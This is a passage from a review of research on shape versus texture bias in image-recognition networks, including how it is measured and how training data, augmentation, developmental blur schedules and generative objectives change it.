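| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| A recipe that mixes pairs of photographs | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
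| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The network trained on mixed pairs of photographs had the highest shape sensitivity of the 32 networks, but its shape bias was slightly below that of the standard network. Adversarial training uses images altered to provoke errors. The strong version shown here more than tripled shape bias, but sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

Kim and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared groups of networks with the standard one. The 12 adversarially trained networks had a significantly higher shape bias on the old test ($p \approx 0.00005$), but their shape preference on the new test did not differ significantly ($p = 0.49$). Three networks trained to name the shape in images with conflicting cues differed significantly from the standard network on the new test ($p = 0.018$) but not on the old one ($p = 0.18$).

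Adversarial training reduced texture sensitivity less than shape sensitivity, so the table doesn't support the explanation that it raises shape bias only by destroying sensitivity to texture. Perhaps these networks can still recognise a clean patch of strawberry skin but not the fainter texture that style transfer lays over another object, or perhaps they give shape more weight when the two cues conflict. REFINED-BIAS can't distinguish between these possibilities because it tests each cue separately. Its shape preference compares a network's success on shapes, such as hourglasses, with its success on textures, such as strawberry skin.

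Kim and colleagues' validation of their test is also partly circular. They decided in advance that four kinds of training should increase shape preference and that adversarial training should not, then treated matching results as evidence for the test. But one of the questions such a test is supposed to answer is whether adversarial training makes a network use shape more. The result also depends on the choice of categories. When they repeated the analysis with categories that have no distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training had a significant effect ($p = 0.006$) and none of the other four did. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it could equally mean that the finding doesn't extend to most objects.

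Their evidence against relying on shape bias alone is stronger, because it doesn't depend on those expectations. They reduced the precision of the internal numbers in several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2, which damages a network without teaching it anything. As accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose, but shape and texture sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS both fell.

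### Whether training data or architecture is responsible

Critics of the cue-conflict test disagree about what should replace it. Kim and colleagues ran their 32 networks through the test designed by Burgert and colleagues and found that training meant to promote shape appeared to move networks towards texture. They count this as a failure of Burgert and colleagues' test, but it is one only if the training had the intended effect. They also note, correctly, that the test still relies on ratios. However, its ratio compares a network with its own performance on unaltered photographs, which Burgert and colleagues also report, so readers can calculate the absolute accuracy.

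Researchers disagree about why networks neglect shape. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information in only one direction, are texture-biased because of their architecture. On this view, only new architectures will help, not more data or augmentation.

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images, and found that reliance on each cue varied considerably with the data. Networks trained on everyday photographs suffered most from loss of local shape. Those trained on most of the medical datasets were especially sensitive to loss of colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to loss of texture. The 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested also share one architecture, but their shape sensitivity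 ranges from 0.43 to 0.85.

Architecture still limits how sensitive a network can be to shape. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that can only combine information within small windows of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. Their shape sensitivities were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24 respectively, and all three were more sensitive to texture than the ordinary ResNet-50. Among the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues compared, those with larger windows generally had higher shape sensitivity (correlation 0.94). These networks also differ in other ways, so window size may not be the whole cause.

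Kayyam's claim is more plausible for global shape than for shape in general. A network could name a contour drawing of an hourglass from local clues, such as the narrow waist, without registering how the parts fit together. Testing whether a network registers how parts fit together requires images with the same parts in different arrangements.

### Tests of global shape

The psychologists Nicholas Baker and James Elder made such images in 2022 by cutting silhouettes in half horizontally, flipping the lower half from left to right and rejoining the halves. Nearly all of the outline stays the same locally, but the whole no longer forms a possible animal. This made recognition harder for people but had little effect on the networks, which suggests that the networks relied on pieces of the outline. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi,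 Konkle and colleagues, 2025) points out that the flip doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and that a plain black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement.

In a study published in iScience in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They turned some into black silhouettes and others into patches of texture without an outline. In another condition, they filled the image with many small copies of an object, which kept the object's details but removed its large outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of recognition across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people when only the silhouette was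 available.

The breadth of the sample makes this a strong result about the networks' behaviour, but the cause of that behaviour is less certain. Silhouettes look nothing like most training photographs, which is the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. Rhein-Zeitung's report under the same headline (2026) mentions a model that took a cat's outline for a crossword puzzle, which has a different shape but is also black and white. The images filled with small copies are ambiguous in another way, because each copy keeps its outline. A network that names them correctly could be using texture or small shapes, as with the crowded bottles in the cue-conflict test.

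Doshi and colleagues hold the local content constant far more strictly. They generate pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produces both pictures at once by removing noise in small steps. At each step it computes one correction that makes the current arrangement more like a wolf and another that makes the rearranged pieces more like an elephant. It then rearranges the elephant correction to match the pieces' original positions and applies both corrections together.

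A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would score about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same answer and fail every pair. Unlike shape bias, the score cannot rise merely because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

The 86 networks ranged from near chance to near the human level. A ResNet-50 scored 17%. The best were vision transformers trained on images paired with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, or on unlabeled images, such as DINOv2. Architecture cannot explain all of the variation, because a vision transformer trained on category labels scored 24%, while a SigLIP model with the same size, patch size and similar ImageNet accuracy scored 78%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, since models of these kinds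 usually also differ in the amount and variety of their training images.

Doshi and colleagues also tested three interventions known to increase shape bias: training on repainted images, adversarial training, and a method that turns off all but the most active units in each layer. All three raised shape bias considerably but raised the configural shape score little or not at all. The published scores all appear to be multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test has only 72 pairs. A score near 20% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed, but not one as large as the difference between the two vision transformers.

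Across all the networks, shape bias and the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The configural score predicted several other abilities better than shape bias did. For example, its correlation with how much a network relies on the object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

To find out how the successful networks achieved high configural shape scores, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could share information in a middle layer of DINOv2, which works with a 16 by 16 grid of patches. When each patch could draw information only from neighbours at most one or two steps away, the score collapsed. When the researchers blocked those neighbours and left the more distant patches available, the score hardly changed. The low-scoring vision transformer depended less on distant patches.

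They also compared representations of the pictures layer by layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made of the same pieces were more alike than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. By the last layers this had reversed, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces were the most alike in every layer.

A network might still succeed without integrating the whole shape by using clues at the joins between neighbouring pieces. Doshi and colleagues argue against this with BagNets, which scored between 1% and 6% even though the best of them named 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. That rules out very small clues at the joins. But a BagNet's window is at most 33 pixels wide and a puzzle piece is 64, so a network with a somewhat larger window could use a contour that crosses from one piece to the next. The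 experiment on DINOv2 has a similar limitation. Two of its patches span 28 pixels, less than half a piece, so the "distant" patches include some within the same piece. The high-scoring networks must use the arrangement of the pieces, but it is still unclear how much of the object they integrate at once.

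## Changing the training images

A classifier can use any property of an image that predicts the label, so researchers can reduce a network's reliance on texture by changing the training images, without changing its design or objective. The usual methods either scramble texture so that it no longer predicts the label or blur it away. Neither guarantees that the network will use the shape of the whole object instead.

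### Textures taken from random paintings

Geirhos and colleagues scrambled texture by repainting each photograph in the style of one of 79,434 paintings, which left its large outlines mostly intact. Training on the repainted set, Stylized-ImageNet, raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. The team used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the cue-conflict images, so that the result would not depend on a single method.

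To check that repainting had removed the local clues, they trained BagNets, which use only small windows of an image, on each set. A BagNet with 9-pixel windows had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50's accuracy fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Classifying the repainted images evidently requires information from wider areas.

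However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets together brought it back to 74.6%, and fine-tuning that network on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%, 0.6 points above the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues present this as a benefit of shape, but the margin is small and their network had extra training that the standard network did not. It started from weights already trained on ImageNet, then trained for another 45 epochs (passes through the training data) on both sets and 60 on the photographs.

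The evidence on robustness is better. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, fog and compression, joint training reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3 and helped with 13 of the 15 kinds. In a separate set of tests, the network trained only on repainted images handled every distortion except blur better than the standard network did. The exception may be due to the many sharp edges in paintings.

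Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to the use of shape, since noise and snow spoil textures more than outlines. However, Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of only 37% for a ResNet-50 trained on both sets. Such training can apparently make a network more robust while it still classifies mostly by texture, so the variety of the images may matter as much as the use of shape.

### Crops, colour, blur and noise

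Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated why these networks tend to classify images by texture rather than shape. If shape is hard for them to learn, changing the training images can have only a limited effect. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. The fairest of their tests used Navon figures, large letters built from small copies of another letter, because the two cues differ only in size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter with fewer examples and less training.

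The preference for texture must then come largely from ordinary ImageNet training, and one cause is the usual practice of training on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop may show plenty of an animal's fur but only half an ear, which makes fur the more dependable clue. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre of the photograph instead, shape bias rose by 5 to 9 points in all four networks. For ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

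They also altered the appearance of half of the training images. On its own, colour distortion raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and noise to 30.7%. Rotating the images by quarter turns had no effect. The gains added up when they combined the changes:

| Training of the ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Images named by shape | Images named by texture | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
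|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied with 75% probability | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

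Shape answers replaced texture answers almost one for one. Their combined share of all answers barely changed, from 60.1% in the top row to 61.6% in the bottom row. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The larger crops made the biggest single difference, and they work by keeping the object's outline in the picture rather than by degrading its texture.

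SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching differently altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels. The training objective explains less of this difference than it first appeared to, because SimCLR also uses colour distortion and blur to make its copies. When Hermann and colleagues altered the label-trained network's images in the same way, its shape bias reached 40.4%. Among other objectives, predicting how far an image had been rotated gave a higher score than training on labels (32.3%), while learning to recognise altered copies of individual photographs gave a lower one (14.4%).

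Architecture had modest effects too. Replacing the convolutions of a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism that vision transformers use, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, the network modelled on the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3%. Among 16 networks with high ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.66), but all 16 still preferred texture.

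A network that prefers texture can still contain shape information. A simple decoder reading the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet recovered the shape category of cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to decode in later layers of both networks. Shape information was therefore available, although the networks mostly classified the images by texture. These figures don't show that training produced the shape information, because there was no comparison to untrained networks.

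### A visual diet from birth to age 25

Babies begin with blurred, washed-out vision, and some vision scientists think this helps them learn to use the overall arrangement of a face or an object. Lu, Thorat and colleagues turned this idea into a training schedule in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025). They collected published measurements of eyesight from birth to 25 years, fitted smooth curves to them, and degraded the training images to match each age. The networks trained for 300 epochs, and a setting called $\alpha$ fixed how many months of life each epoch represented. At two months per epoch, the 300 months of development took up the first 150 epochs.

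Three alterations follow the age. For acuity, the software blurs the image with a Gaussian filter of width

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100 \cdot x},$$

where $w$ is the width of the image in pixels and $x$ is acuity as an optician would write it. A newborn has about 20/600, meaning that it must be 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal sight sees from 600. On an image 224 pixels wide, the filter starts at about 9 pixels and shrinks to 0.3, which is hardly visible.

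For contrast, the software breaks the image down into waves of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deletes those weaker than a threshold. At age $t$ in months the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)} .$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the image, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The setting $\beta$, which is between 0.0001 and 0.0004 in the main variants, determines how high the threshold is at birth. The threshold falls as sensitivity grows, and it falls faster after $\lambda$ months of age.

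To alter colour, the software mixes the original image with a grey copy. The result is fully grey at birth and identical to the original in adulthood. Lu and colleagues tested every network on images without these alterations, regardless of which images it was trained on.

They tried 48 combinations of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ on a small dataset and picked three, then trained a ResNet-50 with each on ecoset, 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The variant chosen for accuracy passed through development fastest, at four months per epoch. It reached a shape bias of 0.70 with an accuracy of 65.0%. The balanced variant reached 0.83 and lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The variant chosen for shape developed slowest, at one month per epoch, and reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range.

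The result for the fastest variant is the most informative, because this network became more accurate while its shape bias doubled. The ordinary network was also a fairly demanding baseline, because its training already avoided small crops and included some blur. Lu and colleagues chose the three settings partly for their shape bias, so the scores may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, although the settings carried over to ImageNet and ecoset without further tuning. The balanced diet also substantially raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels.

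To see which part of the diet raises shape bias, Lu and colleagues trained a network on every combination of the three schedules. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, close to the full diet's 0.85 in this comparison. Acuity alone gave 0.41, and acuity with colour gave 0.44. Each figure comes from a single network, but the difference between 0.73 and 0.41 is large. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong coarse waves carry the structure of an object, while weak ones add little beyond texture.

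Another possible explanation is that the contrast schedule works partly as a longer-lasting blur that adapts to each picture. In most photographs, fine detail has far less power than coarse structure, so a threshold tied to the strongest wave also deletes a lot of fine detail. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the deletion also lasts longer. Comparing the schedule with an ordinary blur that removes as much detail for as long would help to settle this.

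Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a test that doesn't depend on style transfer. It consists of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a market or a forest, together form a hidden shape, such as a guitar or a cat. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them and the variant chosen for shape in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images named it in only 14.3%, even though such training can also produce a high shape bias. This suggests that the diet and style transfer teach networks different things.

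The improvement depended heavily on the strength of the diet. The variant chosen for accuracy, which had twice the ordinary network's shape bias on ecoset, identified only 16.4% of the hidden shapes. The variant with the strongest diet still missed nearly two-thirds of them. A shape formed by the layout of an entire scene is necessarily coarse, which helps any network that ignores fine detail, even if it doesn't combine the parts of an object as people do.

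### Learning from broken contours

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, studied the use of shape through contour integration, the ability to join separate fragments into one outline. They turned photographs of 12 kinds of object, such as bananas and boots, into contour drawings and broke the contours into fragments. In one version the fragments were short line segments that followed the contour, and in the other they were dots with no direction. The number of fragments had nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping.

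Fifty people, 25 for each kind of fragment, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among the 12 categories. They got about half of the pictures right when 35% of the fragments remained. Of the 1,038 networks, 621 could answer directly from their ImageNet categories, and most of these scored barely above chance. The researchers also fitted a simple decoder to every network, using 120 fragmented images at each level. The decoders helped, but on average the networks still improved much less than people did as the fragments became denser. Networks trained on more images tended to do better (correlation 0.81), and a few trained on billions of images came near the human level.

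People recognised the line segments more easily than the dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the integration bias, because only the segments show which way the contour runs. Most networks also had this bias, though it was generally smaller than in people. It grew with the size of the training set (correlation 0.59).

They then tried to produce it by training three ResNet-18 networks, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of the same photographs. The fragmented versions were made of segments for one network, dots for another and both for the third. All three networks ended up with a higher shape bias than the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, but they also became slightly worse at recognising colour images.

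The most useful comparison is with networks trained on intact contour drawings, either alone or alongside the photographs. These networks did not reach the same shape bias, although intact drawings contain no more texture than broken ones. Removing texture from half of the training images is therefore not enough to produce that bias. A network may be able to classify intact drawings from small pieces of line, such as the curve of a handle, whereas a single dot or dash reveals almost nothing about the object until the network combines it with others. This comparison is also cleaner than the one with the network trained only on photographs, because that network was trained with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers).

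The experiment by Lonnqvist and colleagues supports the claim that shape bias rises when a network has to combine scattered pieces. This is broader than their own conclusion, that contour integration leads models to acquire a shape bias. Training with dots alone also raised shape bias above the Stylized-ImageNet level, and dots lack the direction that the study's measure of integration depends on.

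In the 2025 paper, integration bias had a correlation of 0.67 with ImageNet accuracy across 50 networks. The same team was more cautious in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026). They describe human-like integration in networks as limited to coarse scales and seemingly independent of how well the networks recognise objects overall. They also ask whether people might recognise contours and objects through separate processes.

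### Training on blurred and noisy images

Blur is a more natural alteration than repainting, because people see blurred images all the time, at the edge of vision or when the eye is focused at another distance. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on three versions of ImageNet. The first had only clear images. The second, with weak blur, was based on measurements of how out of focus things are during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich, and 69% of its images were clear. The third, with strong blur, was split equally among clear images and images with a blur of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels.

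Weak blur raised shape bias a little. With strong blur, the networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time. Their internal units also came to respond most to coarser patterns. Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 kinds of corruption in a version of ImageNet-C, including several kinds of pixel noise absent from training. Strong blur didn't help with fog, snow, frost or low contrast.

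Blur-trained networks also had higher error consistency with people on the model-vs-human benchmark, but their accuracy there rose too, which can raise error consistency by itself. Wolff and colleagues increased agreement with people by blurring images only when testing a network. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing fine detail, without the network learning new ways to represent objects.

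Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) report less encouraging results in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They trained AlexNet on 16 categories, with half of the training images blurred by 4 pixels. It became about as good as people at recognising blurred objects, but its shape bias rose only slightly. They also tested it on pictures with alternate squares covered in grey, which leaves the overall layout visible. Earlier research had found that people do well on such pictures and a standard network does poorly, and blur training didn't improve the network's performance. The weaker blur probably explains part of the difference from the results of Jang and Tong, whose networks were trained on blurred images more often and with blur up to twice as wide.

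In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) also found that the severity of the distortion mattered. People watched 800 images emerge from heavy blur or noise, 20 people for each, and the researchers recorded how degraded each image still was when people recognised it. They then measured the corresponding thresholds for AlexNet and VGG-19 after training on blur, noise or simulated bad weather. Blur training produced the broadest robustness, but the thresholds of noise-trained networks correlated best with the human ones. Training on weather or milder noise helped less, so the researchers attributed the difference to the strength of the distortion rather than its type.

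This measure compares which images remain recognisable for longest, so it captures more than average robustness. It doesn't identify what the networks use to recognise them. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shift towards coarse patterns, the usual explanation, does not account for visual robustness in networks aligned with neural data.

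### Whether the order of the images matters

The developmental account holds that degraded images help because they come first. The experiments with repainted photographs, colour distortion and Jang and Tong's blur cannot test this, because the networks saw the same mixture of images throughout training. They show that a network relies less on a cue that has become unreliable or has disappeared.

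Direct tests of blur alone mostly suggest that showing networks blurred images before sharp ones has little benefit. Yoshihara and colleagues trained one group of networks on images that went from blurred to sharp and another on a constant mixture of the two. The mixture made networks robust to blur, while the sequence barely improved on ordinary training and raised shape bias the least. Changing the learning rate and the length of training didn't make the sequence effective. According to Jang and Tong, such a sequence fails for objects because the network can recognise blurred pictures at first but quickly loses this ability once sharp ones offer easier clues. The dissertation *Exploring the robust nature of human visual object recognition* reports that the same sequence did help with faces.

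In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) defend the blurred-to-sharp sequence, with a change to prevent forgetting. They train networks on blurred images for the first fifth of the epochs and then mostly on sharp ones, while still including some images at earlier levels of blur. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this lowered the average error on corrupted images from 24.6% to 17.6%. Reversing the order produced an error of 36.0%.

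But the reversed schedule also used far more blur, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. It applied the strongest level for 160 of the 200 epochs, while the proposed schedule began with 13 epochs at that level. A better comparison is with a constant mixture in which 20% of the images were blurred. Its error was 18.0%, so the mixture alone provided about 94% of the improvement. The remaining difference of 0.4 points is smaller than the variation in Raj and Gandhi's results, since they report an average of 18.8% for the same schedule and network elsewhere in the paper. By their formula, one image in five is still blurred after the opening phase, so the later part of the schedule is much like the constant mixture.

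The best evidence that order matters comes from Lu and colleagues. They shuffled the acuity, contrast and colour levels of the balanced diet in time, so that networks trained on the same levels without the progression from infancy to adulthood. With three networks in each condition, the chronological diet gave a consistently higher shape bias from a simulated age of 20 months onwards. It also produced more answers by shape and fewer by texture in the middle and later parts of training. Removing cues cannot explain the difference between the two conditions, because the levels were the same in both, but it could still explain much of the difference between either condition and ordinary training.

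This result may be compatible with the failure of blur sequences. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the acuity schedule alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, so they too found little benefit from gradually sharpening the images. Order may matter mainly for contrast, which changes slowly enough that weak detail stays missing for much of training. The shuffling involved all three schedules, so it can't confirm this. Shuffling levels over the course of training may also differ from mixing them within each small batch of images, as Yoshihara and colleagues did, and it would be harder for an ordered schedule to outperform the mixed version.

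Withholding a cue early in training can also make a network rely on it less after the cue returns. *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks* describes networks trained first on grey, blurred images and then on images with gradually more colour and detail. One of the training sets was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each numeral nearly always appears in its own colour. These networks did significantly better than conventionally trained ones on test digits that broke this pattern, even though colour had become a good clue by the later part of training. But the study didn't test whether the order mattered, and grey images scattered at random through training might have discouraged the use of colour just as well.

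## Changing the training objective: classifying images or modelling them

Altered training images make some cues less useful, but the network still only has to name the object. Researchers can also change the task itself. An ordinary classifier has a discriminative objective, so it learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the image $x$. A generative objective instead rewards a model for assigning high probability to real images. A text-to-image generator, for example, learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an image given a description. Such a model can classify images using Bayes' rule. If all categories are equally common, it should choose the category that makes the image most probable.

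Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* why the training objective could matter. Once a classifier can label most of its training images confidently from one cue, its loss on them is close to zero, so training does little to make it learn other cues. A generative model also has to learn the parts of the image that this cue doesn't determine. For example, a cat's fur doesn't determine where its ears go, and a model that puts the ears in the wrong place gives too little probability to real photographs of cats.

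Their generative classifiers beat discriminative ones on five datasets with misleading clues or unfamiliar test conditions. On composite pictures of birds, the generative classifier was 79% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, while the discriminative one was 32% accurate. But the image models also differed in design and size. The generative one had 395 million parameters, and the discriminative one, ResNet-50, had 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better, so size probably doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, but design might.

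The cleanest comparison used text. Li and colleagues trained one language-model architecture to detect toxic comments in three ways. Learning $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the comment, gave 35.7% accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst. Also learning $p(x)$, the probability of the comment regardless of its label, gave 35.4%. Learning $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the comment given its label, gave 61.4%. So modelling the input helped only when the model had to predict the words from the label. But overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%, so part of the gain may reflect a change in which label the model favours.

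This argument doesn't apply specifically to shape, because a model of whole images has to account for texture and background too. Li and colleagues also compared simple generative and discriminative methods on artificial data with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and many irrelevant ones. The generative method almost ignored the misleading feature when the reliable one varied little within a category, but did worse than the discriminative method when the reliable one varied more. A cat's outline changes with its pose while its fur stays much the same, so by this reasoning generative training might even favour texture, and experiments are needed to test whether it favours shape.

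### Using image generators as classifiers

The claim that generative models classify more like people comes from Jaini and colleagues, who tested three text-to-image generators that nobody had trained to classify. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the researchers add random noise to it and run the model once per category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". Each run produces a reconstruction, and the category with the reconstruction closest to the original wins:

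$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\, w_t \, \lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y_k, t) \rVert^2 \,\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction under category $y_k$, and $w_t$ is the weight of noise level $t$. The average error approximates how improbable the picture is under that category. The third generator, Parti, converts a picture into a sequence of symbols and computes the probability directly.

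On cue-conflict images, Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, compared with 96% for people. The highest-scoring discriminative model, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, reached 87%. Imagen's error consistency of 0.31 was also a record at the time, but Stable Diffusion (0.26) and Parti (0.23) did no better than CLIP.

Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in size, training data, image resolution and the component that processes the prompt. The number of prompts also affects shape bias. CLIP's shape bias rose from 57% with the usual 80 prompts per category to 80% with the single prompt that the generators used, although its accuracy fell from 71% to 55%. This gain, from a change in prompts alone, makes the generators' lead look smaller.

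Jaini and colleagues suspected that the generative models' shape bias came from training with noise. Noise hides fine detail before it hides coarse structure, so a model that learns to work with noisy images may come to rely on the coarse structure. Across all the models, those that were more accurate on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59). Imagen matched people on blurred images but did much worse on images containing only fine detail. When the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with diffusion-style noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images as well. A discriminative objective can evidently produce most of the effect. But noise at test time also cut accuracy to 43% and error consistency to 0.18, below the standard network's 0.21, so the higher shape bias did not make the model's errors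 more human-like.

Other tests show less human-like behaviour. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. The two share a text encoder, so differences in how they process the category names cannot explain the results. Changing an object's background reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's, probably because reconstruction error adds up over the whole picture, so a background that fits the prompt badly counts against the right answer. The diffusion classifier also had more trouble rejecting a caption that was wrong only about a small object in a scene dominated by a larger one.

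This seems to contradict the success of Li and colleagues on birds with misleading backgrounds, but the training differed. Their model learned from bird pictures labelled by type of bird, in which the background was a less reliable clue than the bird. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures collected for other purposes, in which objects mostly appear in their usual surroundings. For a generative classifier trained on such pictures, the background is good statistical evidence of what the object is, whether or not people use it that way.

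### Blurring the test images instead

Imagen differs from most classifiers in input resolution as well as training objective. The version that Jaini and colleagues used shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, while CLIP receives 224 by 224. Shrinking is a form of low-pass filtering, and Wolff and colleagues tested whether it could account for Imagen's scores. They kept the weights of a large OpenCLIP model fixed and changed only the test images. In one condition they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur with a width of 2.5 pixels.

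| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk and enlarged | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

The shrunken images are the fairest test, because Wolff and colleagues took the size from Imagen rather than choosing the one that scored best. Shrinking the images raised a discriminative model's error consistency above Imagen's and brought its shape bias most of the way to Imagen's. The gain of 0.07 is more than twice as large as the differences in the benchmark's ranking that chance could explain. Stronger blur kept raising shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell. Most of the other models they tried, including ResNets and vision transformers trained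 on labels, followed the same pattern. With no extra training, a ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred images, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise.

Wolff and colleagues note that the blur-trained networks of Jang and Tong stayed well below 0.2 in error consistency. They suggest that a network trained on blur learns to recognize blurred images, and so no longer fails on the images that people find hard. That is plausible, but Jang and Tong trained older convolutional networks on far fewer images than OpenCLIP was trained on, and Wolff and colleagues did not train OpenCLIP on blur. The comparison shows that a model can score high without blur training, but the effect of blur training on a model as strong as OpenCLIP is unknown.

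To test whether another filter would work better, they trained one by adjusting 12,544 settings that control how much of each pattern to keep, from coarse to fine and in every direction. They kept OpenCLIP frozen and trained the filter to make the model's successes and failures match people's. To avoid fitting noise, they also pushed the filter towards smoothness and few non-zero settings. The resulting filter mostly kept coarse patterns. Its score of 0.38 probably overstates how well it would do on new images, because it was measured on the same images used to fit the filter. The result supports low-pass filtering as a good choice but doesn't prove that it is the best one.

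### Why blur might bring a model closer to people

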